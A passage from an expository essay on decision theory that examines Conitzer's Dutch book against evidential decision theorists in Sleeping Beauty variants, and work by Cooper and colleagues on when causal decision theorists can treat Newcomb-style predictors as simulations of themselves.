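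Under EDT, she would reject bet 2 only if neutrality failed in one direction. Accepting the bet has a negative value if her credence that she sees both colours is below 24/42, or about 0.571. Accepting would therefore have to give her evidence about the second coin that lowers this credence from 0.667 to below 0.571. Nothing in the story suggests such a connection.

The same difficulty arises with a predictor. Suppose the real participant sits in a white or black room, depending on a coin toss, and the predictor always runs one exact simulation. A second coin decides what the simulated participant sees and whether its choice matters:

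- On heads, the simulated participant sits in a grey room. The predictor ignores its choice and fills the opaque box at random.
- On tails, the simulated participant sits in a room of the opposite colour to the real one, and the predictor follows its choice.

You are in a white room, and you know that the colour of the walls does not affect your decision. You may be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails, with a probability of 1/3 for each. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box if K is below 2M/3, whether they are a halfer or a thirder. Before the coin tosses, the best policy for white and black rooms was to take one box only if K was below M/2. With K at $600,000 and M at $1,000,000, the evidential decision theorist again loses an average of $100,000, now even if they are a halfer. Your choice is still no evidence about whether you are real. A causal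 decision theorist uses a credence of 1/3 in being simulated and follows the best policy.

### Replies to Conitzer

An evidential decision theorist could deny that a choice in the white room is evidence about the black room. Bet 2 is attractive under EDT only if accepting it in one room, compared with refusing it, raises the probability of accepting it in the other by more than a third. Conitzer considers a Beauty whose doctors have found that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms, so she might reasonably treat the decisions as unrelated. But a Dutch book doesn't have to work in every version of the story, and the doctors might instead have found that the room's colour doesn't affect the part of her brain that makes decisions.

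Conitzer thinks the decisions should count as evidence for each other even if Beauty has no medical report. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless you know of some difference between the two sides. This reply seems especially hard for an evidential decision theorist to resist, because the case for one-boxing also relies on evidence about a choice made elsewhere, often by something much less like you than you would be in another room.

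A halfer could try to change the credences by having Beauty think of herself as a random selection from her wakings in white and black rooms only. In a white room, she would then give probability 1/2 to there being a grey room on Tuesday and 1/2 to her seeing both colours. Under EDT, Bet 2 would be worth 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3, exactly its ex ante value, so she would refuse it. Conitzer anticipates this kind of proposal but finds it hard to justify leaving out the grey rooms except by pointing to where the bookmaker offers bets, and credences about the coin shouldn't depend on that.

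Other defenders deny that losing to a Dutch book shows any irrationality. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* takes this position about halfers. The position is most plausible when the bookmaker knows something that Beauty doesn't. For example, a bookmaker who approaches a thirder only on Mondays can make a sure profit from her if she doesn't know the plan. Conitzer's bookmaker has no such advantage. He could go to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty, and choose his bets only by the colour of the room. He could also tell her his whole strategy on Sunday, and she would still accept. Anyone who defends one-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer will also find it difficult to dismiss a guaranteed loss.

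The argument also works without Beauty's poor memory. Conitzer replaces her with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black does, and otherwise both wake in separate rooms. Each twin accepts bet 2 on the assumption that the other would do the same, and together they lose $2 for certain. Conitzer admits that a joint loss is less clearly irrational than an individual one. Rational people can also do badly in a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike the prisoners, the twins want exactly the same thing. The twins also resemble Neal's participants, who both care about the same person's money and can't communicate.

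Beauty could avoid the loss by choosing a single rule for both rooms and valuing it by the probabilities she had on Sunday. Accepting bet 2 would then be worth −$3, so she would refuse it. Armstrong designed his anthropic decision theory partly to extend good decisions from identical copies to agents who are not identical, such as Beauty in her two rooms. He claims only that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory. This solution gives up part of ordinary EDT, because Beauty evaluates the bet without using the evidence that her room is white.

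Conitzer suggests that evidential decision theorists might restrict their theory to cases where an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion or a demon's prediction, and not about other decisions. He isn't sure that anyone can make this distinction coherently. The distinction would be particularly awkward in Neal's scenario, where the demon's prediction is another participant's decision.

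### Which predictors you can treat as simulators

CDT with thirding avoids these traps and agrees with the best policy when the predictor runs exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to predictors who don't run copies. They start with the probability p that you take one box, and ask how the chance of a full box depends on p. If imaginary simulations can reproduce that relationship, you can assign some credence to being one of them and apply CDT.

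The predictor who is right 75% of the time fills the box with probability 1/4 + p/2. You get the same probability if a simulation is run on half of all occasions, or if one is run on every occasion with a 25% chance that the predictor reverses the result. Cooper and colleagues prove that such details don't affect which policies a causal thirder can accept.

Exact reproduction is possible when you can write the chances of a full and an empty box as polynomials in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. A number of simulations equal to the degree of the polynomials is enough. For example, a majority vote among three simulations corresponds to polynomials of degree three.

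Some simple relationships fail this test. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p), so it is certain to fill the box for anyone who decides by tossing a fair coin. A finite number of simulations of a coin-tosser could produce any sequence of choices. The predictor would therefore have to fill the box after every sequence, and so for everyone else too.

You can still approximate this predictor as closely as you like by imagining more simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that such approximations exist whenever the chance of a full box varies continuously with p, meaning that a very small change in p never makes that chance jump. As the approximations improve, the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the original one.

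A second version of Dorothea's prisoner's dilemma with her twin shows what happens as the number of simulations grows. Dorothea has taken a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so if she means to cooperate with probability p, she does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora, the twin, still decides twice, and the chance that she cooperates both times is also 0.8p + 0.1. Her probability of cooperating in each decision therefore involves a square root, which no polynomial reproduces exactly. If Dorothea imagines n simulations behind each decision, cooperating is better for her by about 0.8/(2n + 1) under CDT. This advantage shrinks towards zero as n grows, because she is increasingly likely to be one of the simulations. But it stays positive for large n, so she cooperates, which is also the best policy.

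Cooper and colleagues also have a method that uses no literal simulations. They weight each possible position by how strongly the behaviour there responds to a small change in your policy. With suitable weights, Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being one of Theodora's two decisions, and cooperating is again better. The method requires the relationship between policy and behaviour to be differentiable, meaning it has a definite rate of change at every point. The weights are not unique, so it is hard to interpret them as the credences Dorothea ought to have.

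As with Neal's majority vote, these methods test only whether a policy is stable. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that, with exact copies, a policy passes this test if no small shift towards any act would increase its ex ante value. Bad policies can also pass. In the version of the twins' dilemma with three simulations at each waking, Dorothea can accept the best policy, cooperating with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. She can also accept never cooperating, worth 2.08, or the worst policy, cooperating with probability 0.36, worth about 1.68. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats EDT with double halving and the corresponding test for thirders as alternatives to choosing the best policy in advance.

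These methods fail when the chance of a full box jumps. Suppose the predictor reads your exact probability of taking one box and fills the box only if that probability is 100%. However many simulations you imagine, someone whose probability is extremely close to 100% will almost always produce the same results as someone whose probability is exactly 100%, so the approximations can't reproduce the jump.

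Changing the theory of self-locating credence can't always solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a decision problem with a jump in which CDT rejects the best policy under every such theory that meets two modest conditions. The first is that you give some credence to being any exact copy of you that might exist, and believe that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to choose it. The second is that you give no credence to positions that could never arise under your policy.

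The results also require each copy to randomise independently once the policy is fixed. An absent-minded driver who must do the same thing at both junctions violates this condition, and a causal decision theorist who plans to continue is then tempted to exit. The main results cover only cases where your policy can't vary with what you see, although Cooper and colleagues extend some of them to cases with several possible observations. None of these results depends on the assumption that your act gives you no evidence about who you are, because CDT uses the same credence for every act.
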